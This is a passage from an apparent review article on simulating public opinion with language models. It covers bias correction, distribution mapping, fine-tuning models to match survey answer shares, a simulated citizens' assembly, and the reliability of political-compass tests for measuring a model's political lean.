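If a simulation gives 60% support overall and 72% among people under 30, and a real poll finds 52% overall, subtracting the 8-point overall error from the under-30 figure gives a corrected estimate of 64%. This works when the model makes similar errors for the group and the public. If the two errors are equal in size and have correlation ρ, the correction multiplies the mean squared error of the group estimate by 2(1 − ρ), so it helps only when ρ is above 0.5.

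In weekly U.S. polls, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.89. Across twenty demographic and political groups, Claude Fable 5.2's uncorrected estimates were as accurate as a survey of 27 people in the group. The correction raised that number to 116, and putting the overall result in the prompt and asking again raised it to 163. Using the overall result as the estimate for every group was only as accurate as surveying 15 people, so the model's knowledge of how groups differ contributed a lot. Bang and colleagues froze their procedure and repeated the test on two later polls, where giving the model the overall result again produced large gains.

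*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) applied the same idea across countries. Six models simulated answers to 60 questions in twelve countries. Zerhoudi measured the models' average error on each answer option in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. The mean error in those five fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, which is still too large for most uses of a poll. Subtracting errors taken from unrelated questions raised the error to 24.6 points, so the correction has to be specific to the question.

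### Mapping answers onto a known distribution

Optimal transport is a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with as little total movement as possible. For survey answers, that means moving them the shortest total distance along the scale. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) uses this method to make simulated respondents match published results.

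They first average the simulated respondents' probabilities for each option. Suppose this gives 50%, 30% and 20% for three ordered options, while real people gave 30%, 40% and 30%. The plan that matches the real answers with the least change to the simulated ones, while preserving their order, is as follows.

| Simulated option | Stays at option 1 | Goes to option 2 | Goes to option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
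| Option 1 (50%) | 30 points | 20 points | 0 |
| Option 2 (30%) | 0 | 20 points | 10 points |
| Option 3 (20%) | 0 | 0 | 20 points |
| Total after mapping | 30% | 40% | 30% |

The researchers then apply these proportions to every simulated respondent. A simulated respondent who was certain to choose option 1 now has a 60% chance of choosing it and a 40% chance of choosing option 2. The group's total matches the human figures exactly, and respondents keep their order along the scale. Researchers can base the mapping on the whole public's answers, or do it separately for Democrats, independents and Republicans if a poll reports results by party.

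Once the mapping has supplied the answer shares, the model no longer predicts them, so a perfect match with the poll is not evidence that the simulation works. The model still has to predict how one person's answers to different questions are related, whether that person would give the same answers again, and how new information affects opinions.

Ordinary personas with demographic traits and a party do badly on the first of these. Before any mapping, their opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers. On the main survey, after mapping to the whole public's answers, the correlations between unrelated issues were still 1.5 times as strong as real people's for a Qwen model and 2.4 times as strong for a Gemma model. The mapping handles each question separately, so it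 can't produce a persona who follows the party on taxes but not on climate.

Latent-predisposition personas are meant to fix this. Each persona also receives a level of interest in politics, priorities among six basic values, and views on particular issues that differ from its party's. The researchers draw these traits at random and don't fit them to survey answers. They also sharpen the model's answer probabilities so a persona usually repeats its answer when asked again.

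The error is the distance between the simulated and human tables of correlations. Two human samples were 1.10 apart. On the main survey with the Qwen model, after mapping by party, ordinary personas scored 1.65 and the new ones 1.68. But the ordinary personas repeated their answers only about half as reliably as real people, and random answering weakens overly strong correlations, bringing them closer to the human ones. With reliability held at 90% of the human level, the new personas scored 1.65 and the best alternative 2.15. At that level, the new personas also had the lowest error in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys.

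A program with no language model, which drew each answer at random from the real shares for the respondent's party, scored 1.97. The language model adds information beyond the party results, but the improvement is modest. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a commercial model, the new personas did worse after mapping by party than ordinary personas told to hold mixed views.

A survey experiment on news stories tests the model's predictions more cleanly, because the researchers fitted the mapping only to simulated respondents who had seen no story. Real opinions on a story's topic moved by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Ordinary personas on the Qwen model moved by 0.64, and the new personas by 0.39 to 0.48, still about four times the real shift.

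### Choosing personas by their answers

Another approach leaves the model's answers alone and changes which personas are in the sample. Importance sampling gives more weight to personas whose answers are common among real people but rare in the simulated sample. If *x* is a full set of answers, the weight is

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{human}}(x)}{p_{\text{persona}}(x)}.$$

This is the poststratification weight, calculated from people's answers instead of their backgrounds. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, applied it to more than 160,000 personas written from people's posts on Reddit, Twitter and blogs. A model answered a 50-item personality questionnaire as each persona, and the researchers compared the answers with those of about a million people who had taken the test. They kept the 70% of personas with the highest weights,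 matched these to human respondents by optimal transport, and sampled 5,000, favouring personas whose answers were close to those of their human matches.

On the questionnaire used to select the personas, their average distance from the human answers was 0.186, compared with 0.263 for a random sample from the same pool. On three other psychological questionnaires, the average distance was 0.226 for the selected personas and 0.239 for the random sample. The best existing public set of personas scored 0.337 on those three, so nearly nine-tenths of the selected personas' advantage over it came from the pool and only about a tenth from the selection.

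Hu and colleagues matched personality, which doesn't guarantee a match on political opinions. Bang and colleagues tried a simpler version in their study of political surveys, reweighting ordinary personas to match published answer shares. This left the correlation error on the main survey essentially unchanged, at 1.67. If nearly every simulated Democrat gives the party's usual answers, there are few who answer differently to give more weight to.

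### Simulated rates inside MRP

MRP uses information from similar cells to estimate each cell, and a language model's simulated answers could also provide information. Kim compared several ways of using these answers in the Korean media survey, so the results concern media use, not politics.

Kim registered the design in advance and ran ten estimators on samples of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 people, repeating each test on 200 samples. Kim scored the estimates against each sex and age group's rate of use in the full survey of 8,675 people.

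When no group was deliberately left out of the sample, MRP was the most accurate of the methods that used only the sample. Its average error fell from 8.8 points with 50 people to 3.0 with 800. With 100 people, MRP was about as accurate as simple group averages were with four times as many, and it was still clearly more accurate than those averages when both used 800.

In a harder test, Kim removed one group from the sample entirely and estimated its rate from the others. One registered method treated the simulated rate $p_s$ as prior information, to be updated with real answers:

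$$\hat{\theta}_s=\frac{y_s+\kappa\,p_s}{n_s+\kappa},$$

where $y_s$ of the group's $n_s$ respondents use the service and κ sets the weight of the simulation. With no respondents in the group, this formula returns $p_s$ unchanged, however many people from other groups are in the sample. The error was 14.4 points with both 50 and 800 respondents, worse than assigning the overall average to every group.

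A second registered method worked more like rectification. It estimated how the simulation's error varied with age in the observed groups, then subtracted the error predicted for the missing group. With 50 respondents, its average error was lower than MRP's, but not consistently enough to meet the registered standard. From 400 respondents, MRP clearly had the lower error.

After seeing these results, Kim added the simulated rate to the MRP regression as a covariate, that is, as another predictor:

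$$\log\frac{\theta_s}{1-\theta_s}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{sex}_s+\alpha^{\text{age}}_{a(s)}+\gamma\,(z_s-\bar{z}).$$

Here $z_s$ is the log-odds of the simulated rate, and the regression estimates γ from the observed groups. If the simulated log-odds are too high by the same amount for every group, subtracting the average $\bar{z}$ removes the error. If the simulated differences between groups are too large, a smaller γ can shrink them.

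| Method, with 50 respondents and none from the target group | Average error |
|---|---|
| MRP with Gemini's simulated rates as a covariate | 8.3 points |
| EXAONE's simulated rates, corrected for bias | 9.5 points |
| MRP with a more detailed model of age and sex | 9.9 points |
| MRP with EXAONE's simulated rates as a covariate | 10.3 points |
| Standard MRP | 11.1 points |
| EXAONE's simulated rates as a prior | 14.4 points |

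With Gemini, the covariate improved on standard MRP at every sample size, by 2.8 points with 50 respondents and 0.9 with 800. With EXAONE, the gain was under a point, and improving the regression itself helped more. When no group was left out of the sample, the covariate clearly helped only with Gemini and 50 respondents. Kim calls the covariate results exploratory because the method was not in the registered plan.

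An earlier human survey was more useful than any of these simulations in the small samples. Using each group's rate from the previous year's full survey gave an average error of 3.7 points with no new respondents. Standard MRP was also overconfident. When no group was missing, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 82% to 86% of the time, and the versions with simulated rates did no better overall.

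## Training a model to reproduce a population's opinions

Rectification and mapping leave the model unchanged and correct its answers afterwards. A researcher with enough past survey data can instead fine-tune the model so that the probability it gives each answer option matches the share of each group that chose it. Most of this work is meant to improve poll predictions. Some is meant to change the views a chatbot gives by default, which raises the question of whether a model should match the public at all.

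### How the training works

Each training example pairs a group of people with a survey question. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) describe the group by its answer to an earlier survey question. For Southerners, the prompt begins with a question about where the respondent lives and the answer "C. South". The new question and its lettered options follow, and the software reads the model's probability for each letter.

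The target is the group's real opinion distribution. To calculate an option's share, the researchers add up the survey weights of the group members who chose it and divide by the total weight of those who answered. The target therefore includes the pollster's corrections for nonresponse.

The loss is a number that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the target. If $H_{g,q}(i)$ is the share of group *g* that chose option *i* on question *q*, and $M_{g,q}(i)$ is the model's probability for that option, training minimises

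$$L=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(g,q)\in D}\;\sum_i H_{g,q}(i)\,\log M_{g,q}(i),$$

where *D* is the set of training pairs. Apart from a constant, this is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model's.

The model gives each answer letter a raw score, which the software converts into a probability. The slope of the loss with respect to the raw score for letter $i$ is $M(i)-H(i)$, the model's probability for that letter minus the group's share. Suppose a group answers (0.40, 0.35, 0.20, 0.05) and the model gives (0.70, 0.20, 0.08, 0.02). The slopes are then 0.30, −0.15, −0.12 and −0.03, so training lowers the first option's score and raises the other three. The slopes reach zero when the two distributions are equal. Suh and colleagues use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original network fixed and trains a small set of added parameters.

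### Predicting new questions and new groups

Suh and colleagues built their training data, called SubPOP, from 53 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel. It contains 3,229 questions and the answers of 22 groups, each defined by one trait such as region, party or religion, for a total of about 70,000 group-question pairs. They tested the trained models on 500 contentious OpinionQA questions, which come from other waves of the same panel, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

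They compared training with several kinds of prompting. Some prompts only described the group, while others also gave the group's real answer shares on the five most similar training questions. The table lists the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers, using the best prompt for each model.

| | Pew, best prompt | Pew, after training | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, after training |
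|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Giving every option an equal share produces a distance of 0.178 on the Pew questions and 0.208 on the General Social Survey, so prompting the smallest model was hardly better than this baseline. Training cut the distance by 32% to 40% on the Pew questions and by 34% to 42% on the General Social Survey. The paper's abstract reports a reduction of up to 46%, which is more than these distances imply. Sampling noise alone would put a random resample of the real respondents at a distance of about 0.03, and even the best trained model is three times that far from the real answers.

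The prompting baseline is probably weaker than one a researcher could get today. All four models are base models, and the prompts with example shares asked them to write out percentages in a fixed format, a task that suits post-trained models better. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that newer post-trained models do this fairly well.

Training also helped with groups that were not in the data. It closed an average of 47% of the gap between prompting Llama 2 7B and the resampling limit for the 22 groups in SubPOP, and 43% for 23 other groups. SubPOP contains no age groups, but the improvement for them was about as large as for the rest. The result was weakest for people whose race Pew records as "Other", a category so mixed that its name gives little information about its members' opinions.

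A model could improve its predictions for every group by learning how Americans in general answer and ignoring the group in the prompt. Suh and colleagues checked for this by comparing the predictions for one group with the real answers of another. Real groups disagree more when their education levels are further apart. The trained model reproduced this pattern, even for education levels missing from its training data, but the untrained model did not.

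More training data would improve the results, but slowly. Training on a quarter of SubPOP already gave 72% to 78% of the improvement from the full dataset. Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data to reach a distance of 0.07. The panel runs about 20 surveys a year, so it would take more than 60 years to supply that many questions.

These tests use new questions, but they don't measure how well the models predict future opinion, because some of the training surveys are more recent than the test surveys. Each group in SubPOP is also defined by only one trait, while poststratification needs estimates for combinations of traits, such as young women without a degree. Suh and colleagues do not establish how well the models predict the opinions of those narrower groups.

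### Populations in many countries

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven models in much the same way on the World Values Survey, with countries as the groups. They asked the models how someone from a given country, such as Andorra, would answer each question. They held out African countries, a set of middle-income countries and some of the questions from training.

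Their main score is based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. Training raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's average score from 0.61 to 0.82. The Llama and Vicuna models did better on new countries than on new questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct, for instance, scored 0.88 to 0.89 on familiar questions in new countries but about 0.78 on new questions. The three distilled Qwen models showed no clear difference between the two. Training also helped on a separate Pew survey of global attitudes, where Llama 3 8B Instruct's score rose from about 0.61 to 0.76.

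Much of the gain had little to do with the country. When Cao and colleagues replaced the country in the prompt with a random one, the trained Llama 3 8B Instruct still scored 0.79, so it kept more than four-fifths of its improvement. Across the seven models, the share kept ranged from about half to nine-tenths. Training did make the models more sensitive to the country, as Cao and colleagues conclude from the drop in score, but its larger effect was to teach them how people anywhere tend to spread their answers over a set of options.

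Shuffling the answer options lowered the same model's average score by 0.04, about as much as naming the wrong country did. Cao and colleagues consider this small compared with the total gain from training, but it is not small compared with the part of the gain that depends on the country. With or without training, the predictions also varied less from country to country than real answers do. Cao and colleagues advise caution about using such models in place of surveys.

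### Keeping the variety of real answers

Suh and colleagues matched groups' opinions more closely when they trained Llama 2 7B on the share of each group that chose each answer than when they trained it only on the group's most common answer. The distance on the Pew questions was 0.106 with the full shares and 0.163 with the most common answer. Repeating each question many times, with answers in their real proportions, worked almost as well as using the shares directly (0.107). Researchers can therefore train on individual people's answers if they have enough of them.

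Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how many are enough. They used the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt agree:

$$C(p)=\sum_i p(i)^2.$$

On this measure, a 50–50 split scores 0.50 and a 90–10 split scores 0.82. The ratio is the model's score divided by the human score, so a ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little. Before training, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on three large surveys. After about 3,000 training examples, all four stayed within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on a small dataset could make the ratio worse, though. Qwen3.5 2B began close to the human level, but early training raised its ratio on the General Social Survey to as much as 2.2 before more data brought it down.

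A model can match a population's variety of opinion without matching the opinions themselves, since a 70–30 split and a 30–70 split have the same *C*. But Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap in *C* can't exceed the square root of the divergence that training minimises, so a model that closely fits the answer shares must also have roughly the right variety.

Reinforcement learning that rewards a model for matching individual people creates the same conflict as in the vaccine example. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, base the reward on how closely the frequencies of the model's answers match the group's. Compared with a reward for accuracy alone, this reduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's answers and the group's by 34.5% on questions like those in training, but by only 14.6% on held-out questions.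 Accuracy on individual answers did not fall.

All these methods treat each question separately, so a simulated respondent may still combine answers in a way no real person does. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) combines two trained models. One estimates the answer shares for each question, and the other generates complete questionnaires. The method then reweights and resamples whole questionnaires until their totals match the estimated shares, much as raking reweights whole respondents, so each simulated person's answers stay together. On two large social surveys, the method improved accuracy on combinations of answers and remained competitive on single questions.

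### Effects outside the survey

Training on multiple-choice survey answers may not change what a chatbot tells its users. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on the whole U.S. public's answer shares, with no group in the prompt. The average distance between the model's answer shares and the public's was 0.13 on new questions, compared with about 0.22 across the dataset before this training. Jo then asked both versions of the model eight open questions, a hundred times each, including what they thought of the death penalty and universal healthcare, and found no discernible difference between their free-text replies.

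The comparison was informal and the model had only a billion parameters, but the result suggests that a better survey score does not necessarily mean a chatbot's politics have changed. Flattening the untrained model's probabilities with a single temperature setting had already reduced the distance to 0.17, so more than half of the improvement required no new knowledge of public opinion.

As a side effect, the training made the model less accurate and less certain on almost all of the 15 subjects that Jo plotted from a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo suspects that learning to spread probability over answer letters interfered with its answers to questions with one right answer.

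### A simulated citizens' assembly

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wanted to change a model's own preferences. They ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, repeat this for many pairs, and fit a score, called a utility, to each outcome. When they did this for 150 U.S. policy proposals, most of the models they tested clustered together, consistent with earlier reports that models lean left. Their remedy imitates a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected people meet to deliberate on a contested issue.

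The simulated version works as follows:

1. For each pair of outcomes, the software draws six profiles from the 2023 American Community Survey. A profile gives a person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state.
2. It assigns each profile a party, Democrat or Republican, with equal probability.
3. Llama 3.3 70B plays each citizen and votes for one of the two outcomes.
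4. The share of the six votes for each outcome becomes the training target for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

The loss is the two-option version of the one above, plus a penalty for changing the smaller model's internal activity on ordinary instructions. After training on 10,196 pairs, the model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6% of new pairs, up from 73.2%.

That figure is weak evidence about politics, because the experiments included outcomes such as receiving a kayak. Mazeika and colleagues write only that political bias is "visibly reduced" in a plot, and give no number. The plot compresses the utilities for the 150 policies into two dimensions and shows the models beside well-known politicians.

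The random assignment of parties to the assembly's members is a serious weakness. The American Community Survey doesn't record party, so Mazeika and colleagues drew it at random instead of taking it from a political survey. The assembly has only Democrats and Republicans, but in one 2021 Pew wave they made up 35% and 29% of respondents, so the assembly leaves out more than a third of the public. The equal split between the parties matters less. If 90% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans support a policy, an equal split gives 55% support, while the Pew ratio gives about 58%.

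As in random silicon sampling, drawing party separately from the other traits removes the correlation between them, so a simulated Black woman is as likely to be a Republican as a simulated white farmer. Party had the strongest influence on simulated votes in earlier work, so the census profiles may add little beyond the appearance of a representative sample.

The targets are also noisy because each panel has only six citizens. On an issue that divides people strictly by party, a panel splits three to three only 31% of the time. In the other 69%, the majority view is that of whichever party happened to get more seats. Training on thousands of pairs averages out some of this noise.

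The instructions to the citizens told Democrats not to assume far-left ideologies and Republicans not to assume moderate ones. Both instructions push the assembly to the right, so some of its shift away from the left may come from the prompt rather than the census.

The other major weakness is that no human voted. The target is one model's simulation of how Americans would choose, including any stereotypes and false unanimity in that simulation. The 90.6% measures how well a small model learned to copy a larger one. Llama 3.3 70B also simulated the politicians in the plot, so the same model supplied both the training target and the reference points for judging the result. Suh and colleagues' targets, in contrast, came from real respondents. A fair test of the assembly would compare its votes with a survey on the same pairs.

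### Whether a model should match the public

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a developer who leaves a model's preferences alone is accepting whatever values emerged in training, and that a representative body of citizens is a more defensible source of values. On this view, a tool that a whole society uses should reflect that society rather than the people who happened to write or rate its training data.

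Their argument relies on the authority of real assemblies, whose members discuss an issue before they decide. The simulated citizens vote without discussion, so the result is closer to that of a quick poll. A defender of matching would need a separate argument for why a chatbot should adopt the results of a poll.

Santurkar and colleagues warn against optimising for OpinionQA, partly because a model that matches people's opinions perfectly also reproduces their prejudices, such as racist views. Even if a survey finds that most people hold an opinion, that doesn't make it right, and someone still has to decide whether a chatbot should repeat it.

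A distribution of opinions also doesn't determine what a chatbot should tell one person. Suppose again that the public splits 60 to 40 on whether abortion should be legal. A chatbot that draws its answers in those proportions tells six users in ten that it should be legal and the other four that it shouldn't. Its answers match the public overall, but each user gets a one-sided answer chosen by chance. If the chatbot always gives the majority view, every user hears the same side and its answers no longer match the public. It could report the 60–40 split, which is useful, but then it is describing public opinion rather than sharing it. Jo mentions another goal, Overton alignment, which usually means setting out the range of reasonable views in a single response.

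Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two abilities that Santurkar and colleagues measure separately. Representativeness is how well a model's default answers match a population. Steerability is how well its answers match a group named in the prompt. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy, and the parties are equal in size. A model that adopts the average of 55% is 25 points away from each party, and a researcher can't recover the parties' opinions from that average alone. A steerable model can give 80% for Democrats and 30% for Republicans, which a researcher can weight to get 55%.

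Suh and colleagues train for steerability, while Jo's model and the citizens' assembly learn an average. Steerability lets a model represent every group instead of choosing one set of opinions for everyone, but Santurkar and colleagues note that a model which adapts to each user's group could deepen polarisation and create echo chambers. In their tests, prompting with a group's name brought most models somewhat closer to that group's opinions, but the models still represented some groups better than others.

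The moral objections concern what a chatbot tells its users, so they have much less force against a model that only predicts survey answers. Suh and colleagues propose using their model to pilot-test surveys and to find groups that a survey should oversample, not to replace respondents. For these uses, the model has to reproduce prejudiced answers as faithfully as any others, because leaving them out would make its predictions wrong.

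## Political questionnaires as tests of a model's lean

Measuring a model's own lean requires a test that turns its default answers into a political position. Most studies have used online quizzes that people take out of curiosity or before an election. These are quick to run and give either a point on a chart or a list of matching parties. But their makers wrote them for people, and some have never published the scoring rules.

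### From agreement to coordinates

The Political Compass Test consists of 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". The respondent picks one of four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website then returns two coordinates between −10 and 10. One runs from the economic left to the economic right, the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Each coordinate is a sum of points:

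$$C=c_0+\sum_{i=1}^{62}w_i(a_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the answer to statement *i*, $w_i(a_i)$ is the number of points that answer adds on the axis, and $c_0$ is a constant.

The makers don't publish the points, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* worked them out by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website and fitting the formula to most of the returned coordinates. The fitted formula predicted the rest almost exactly. Eighteen statements count only towards the economic axis and 43 only towards the social one. One statement, about whether a free market needs restrictions on monopolies, doesn't count at all. Moving from one extreme option to the other changes the score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic statement and 0.47 for a social one. A few changed answers can therefore move a model's economic position noticeably.

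The 8 Values quiz also converts agreement into scores, but on four scales: equality against markets, nation against internationalism, liberty against authority, and tradition against progress. Voting-advice quizzes, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and Switzerland's Smartvote, instead report how closely the user's answers match those of parties or candidates who answered the same questions. A model "leans left" on such a quiz if its answers match those of left-wing parties most closely.

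The choice of questions can decide that result. If a model agrees with the left on climate and with the right on immigration, its best match depends on how many questions the quiz has on each. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) points out that voting-advice quizzes typically have only 20 to 65 statements, picked by experts, which makes such selection bias hard to avoid.

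Faulborn and colleagues note that there is little documentation of how the makers of the Political Compass Test developed its statements, or how and with whom they tested them. Some statements are loaded, and one is about astrology. The test has been online since 2001 with few apparent changes, and there is no reason to think that its zero point matches the average voter's position in any country. Other popular quizzes have even weaker credentials. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, observe that several studies used a "political coordinates test" from a website that also offers a quiz on which Greek god you resemble.

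Some researchers write their own scoring key instead. Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, had people and language models label each Political Compass statement by its direction on both axes. Agreement between the human and model labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.726, which is acceptable but shows that the political meaning of some statements is disputable.

### Agreement bias

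Suppose a quiz has ten statements, each worth one point. Agreeing with seven of them counts as left and agreeing with the other three counts as right, while disagreeing counts for the opposite side. A model that agrees with everything gets seven points for the left and three for the right, so it scores a net four points left even if it has no political views. A model that disagrees with everything scores a net four points right.

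Survey researchers call the habit of agreeing regardless of content agreement bias, or acquiescence. To see how it mixes with a real lean, let $k_i$ be −1 if agreeing with statement *i* counts as left and +1 if it counts as right. Let $a_i$ be the model's average answer, from −1 (always disagrees) to +1 (always agrees), and suppose it has two parts:

$$a_i=b+k_i v.$$

Here *b* is the tendency to agree with anything and *v* is the political lean, positive for the right. The quiz score is then

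$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{10}k_i a_i=b\sum_{i=1}^{10}k_i+10v=-4b+10v.$$

If *b* = 0.5, a model with no lean scores two points left, and a model that leans right with *v* = 0.2 scores zero. If the researcher reverses the meaning of every statement and asks again, the first term changes sign and the score is 4*b* + 10*v*. Averaging the two scores removes *b*. A quiz with five statements in each direction also removes *b*, without a second round.

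The Political Compass Test has nine economic statements in each direction, but its social statements split 31 to 12. Giving the same extreme answer to every statement therefore leaves the economic score at about 0 but puts the social score 4.36 points from the centre. This is close to the roughly 4.5 points expected from the weights (19 surplus statements at half of 0.47 points each).

One prompt in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", had an effect that looks like agreement bias. When the models wrote out an answer before choosing an option, this prompt moved the social score in the authoritarian direction for all twelve model versions, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. Agreement rose by an average of 1.32 steps on the four-option scale for a statement about racial superiority and 1.20 steps for the statement about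 astrology. The rise on astrology suggests that the models had become more inclined to agree with statements in general, rather than more authoritarian.

The wording of a statement can trigger the same tendency. Faulborn and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass statement that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, which counts as a right-wing answer. It also agreed with a statement from the World Values Survey, an international academic survey, that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, which counts as a left-wing answer.

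### What happened without the forced choice

Röttger and colleagues found twelve earlier studies that gave the Political Compass Test to a language model. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options. Only three did more than repeat the same prompt to check whether their results were robust.

Röttger and colleagues then gave the test to ten models without instructing them to pick an option. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never picked one, and the fourth GPT model did so once. Mistral 7B picked an option most often, but failed to do so for about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 answers that picked no option, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides. Only 6 were outright refusals. A balanced answer is a reasonable response to a political statement, but the test cannot score it.

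The forcing instructions, one of which added "or I will lose my job" to the request, also worked better on some models than on others. GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers under any of the instructions. The Llama 2 models complied with a plain order to pick an option but stopped answering when the prompt threatened bad consequences. A study that forces answers therefore measures models under unusual conditions that affect each one differently.

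Small changes of wording also affected the results. The researchers asked Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 for their "opinion", "view", "perspective" and so on, in ten versions with the same meaning. The table shows the two versions that produced the most different results for each model.

| Model | One wording (economic, social) | Another wording | Distance | Statements on which the answer changed sides |
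|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | (−3.6, −5.2) | (−6.0, −3.5) | 2.9 | 14 of 62 |
| GPT-3.5 | (−1.5, −1.9) | (−3.2, −4.4) | 3.0 | 23 of 62 |

The last column counts changes across all ten versions. Each distance is larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for the 2020 election. Both models still stayed in the libertarian-left quarter under every wording. When the models could answer in free text, their positions changed again.

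These models are now old. Löhr and colleagues tested eight newer ones, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, and all eight came out left-libertarian. But the researchers also required the models to answer every statement with only "agree" or "disagree". Changing the language of the test had large effects. GPT-4.1-mini's Czech scores differed from its English scores by 0.49 on the economic axis and 0.57 on the social axis, on a scale from −1 to 1.

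### Three hundred versions of the test

*Navigating the digital spectrum*, from September 2026, measures how much such choices matter by varying many of them at once. It tests eight open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. The settings included 14 languages, five wordings of the instruction, four styles of answer label and several orders of the options. There were too many combinations to test them all, so the researchers sampled 300 that covered each setting evenly. For each statement, they read the model's probabilities for the four options and used them to calculate an average score. They also reversed the options and their labels, which cancelled out the models' preference for certain letters and positions.

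On average over all these versions, the larger models leaned libertarian-left. For each statement, the researchers also took the option with the highest probability, and they counted how often it pointed towards the libertarian left. They corrected the social figures for the 31-to-12 imbalance, so a model whose answers don't depend on the content scores 50%.

| Model | Economic statements | Social statements |
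|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 55% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 59% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 65% | 64% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67% | 69% |

Even the most consistent model answered against its overall lean on about three in ten statements. The smallest Gemma model scored near the centre of the chart even though it picked a "strongly" option on nearly 80% of the statements. Its answers had no consistent direction, so they cancelled out.

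A model can also score near the centre because it chooses milder answers. When Gemma 3 27B was told to answer as a centrist, its share of "strongly" answers to economic statements fell from 61% to 21%, but its share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71% to 64%. The chart would show a move to the centre, even though the model mostly stayed on the same side and expressed its positions less strongly.

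Language was one of the largest influences, typically shifting a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. For comparison, Gemma 3 12B's average economic score was −2.73. Languages with less training data did not differ from the others in any simple way. In every language, a model told to answer as a libertarian leftist scored closer to the libertarian-left corner than to the opposite one. The wording of the instruction and the order of the options also had measurable effects in all seven models above 1 billion parameters. The style of the answer labels did too, with one exception.

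Having the model write an answer before choosing an option may matter more. With Qwen's reasoning mode on, writing first gave scores 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian than reading the probabilities directly. The comparison used only 12 matching prompts per model, so the size of these differences is uncertain. Without reasoning, the differences were smaller and could be due to chance.

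The study also helps explain why Röttger and colleagues saw such large swings. They set the temperature to zero, so each model always gave its most likely answer. At that setting, a new wording can flip the answer even if it only lowers the probability of agreeing from 51% to 49%. In the 2026 study, total uncertainty was about the same at every temperature. At low temperatures it appeared as sensitivity to the prompt, and at high temperatures as variation between answers to the same prompt.

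Averaging over 300 versions gives a steadier number than a single run, but it can't show that the number measures ideology, because every version contains the same 62 statements. The results cover only two families of open models, all less capable than the leading commercial systems.

### Reversed statements from an academic survey

Faulborn and colleagues tried to fix both the statements and the format. They took political statements from the World Values Survey, whose designers have documented and tested it over decades, and compared the results with those from the Political Compass Test. GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase and a politically reversed version of each statement. They introduced each of the three versions in ten ways, which made 30 prompts per statement. Eleven models answered mostly in free text, and a classifier sorted 88,110 answers by whether they agreed or disagreed with the statement.

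Their bias formula gives 0 to the model that agrees with all ten statements in the example. Even so, most post-trained models came out left of centre, and none was clearly on the right. Post-trained versions were to the left of base versions in all three families where the researchers could compare them. GPT-4 was close to the centre.

The choice of questionnaire still affected the result. GPT-3.5 looked considerably further left on the Political Compass Test than on the World Values Survey. The two questionnaires also ranked the models differently. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair the same way, was 0.71 on economic issues and 0.60 on cultural ones. Ignoring ties, this means the questionnaires ordered roughly one pair of models in seven differently on economics and one in five on culture.

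Base models remained erratic. Llama 2 7B scored moderately left when prompted with "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and far to the right with "Please respond to the provided statement". The classifier was also unsure about many answers, so the researchers dropped a third of the data. The survey's long record supports using it with people, but it isn't evidence that the same statements measure a stable trait in a language model.

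### Human answers as context

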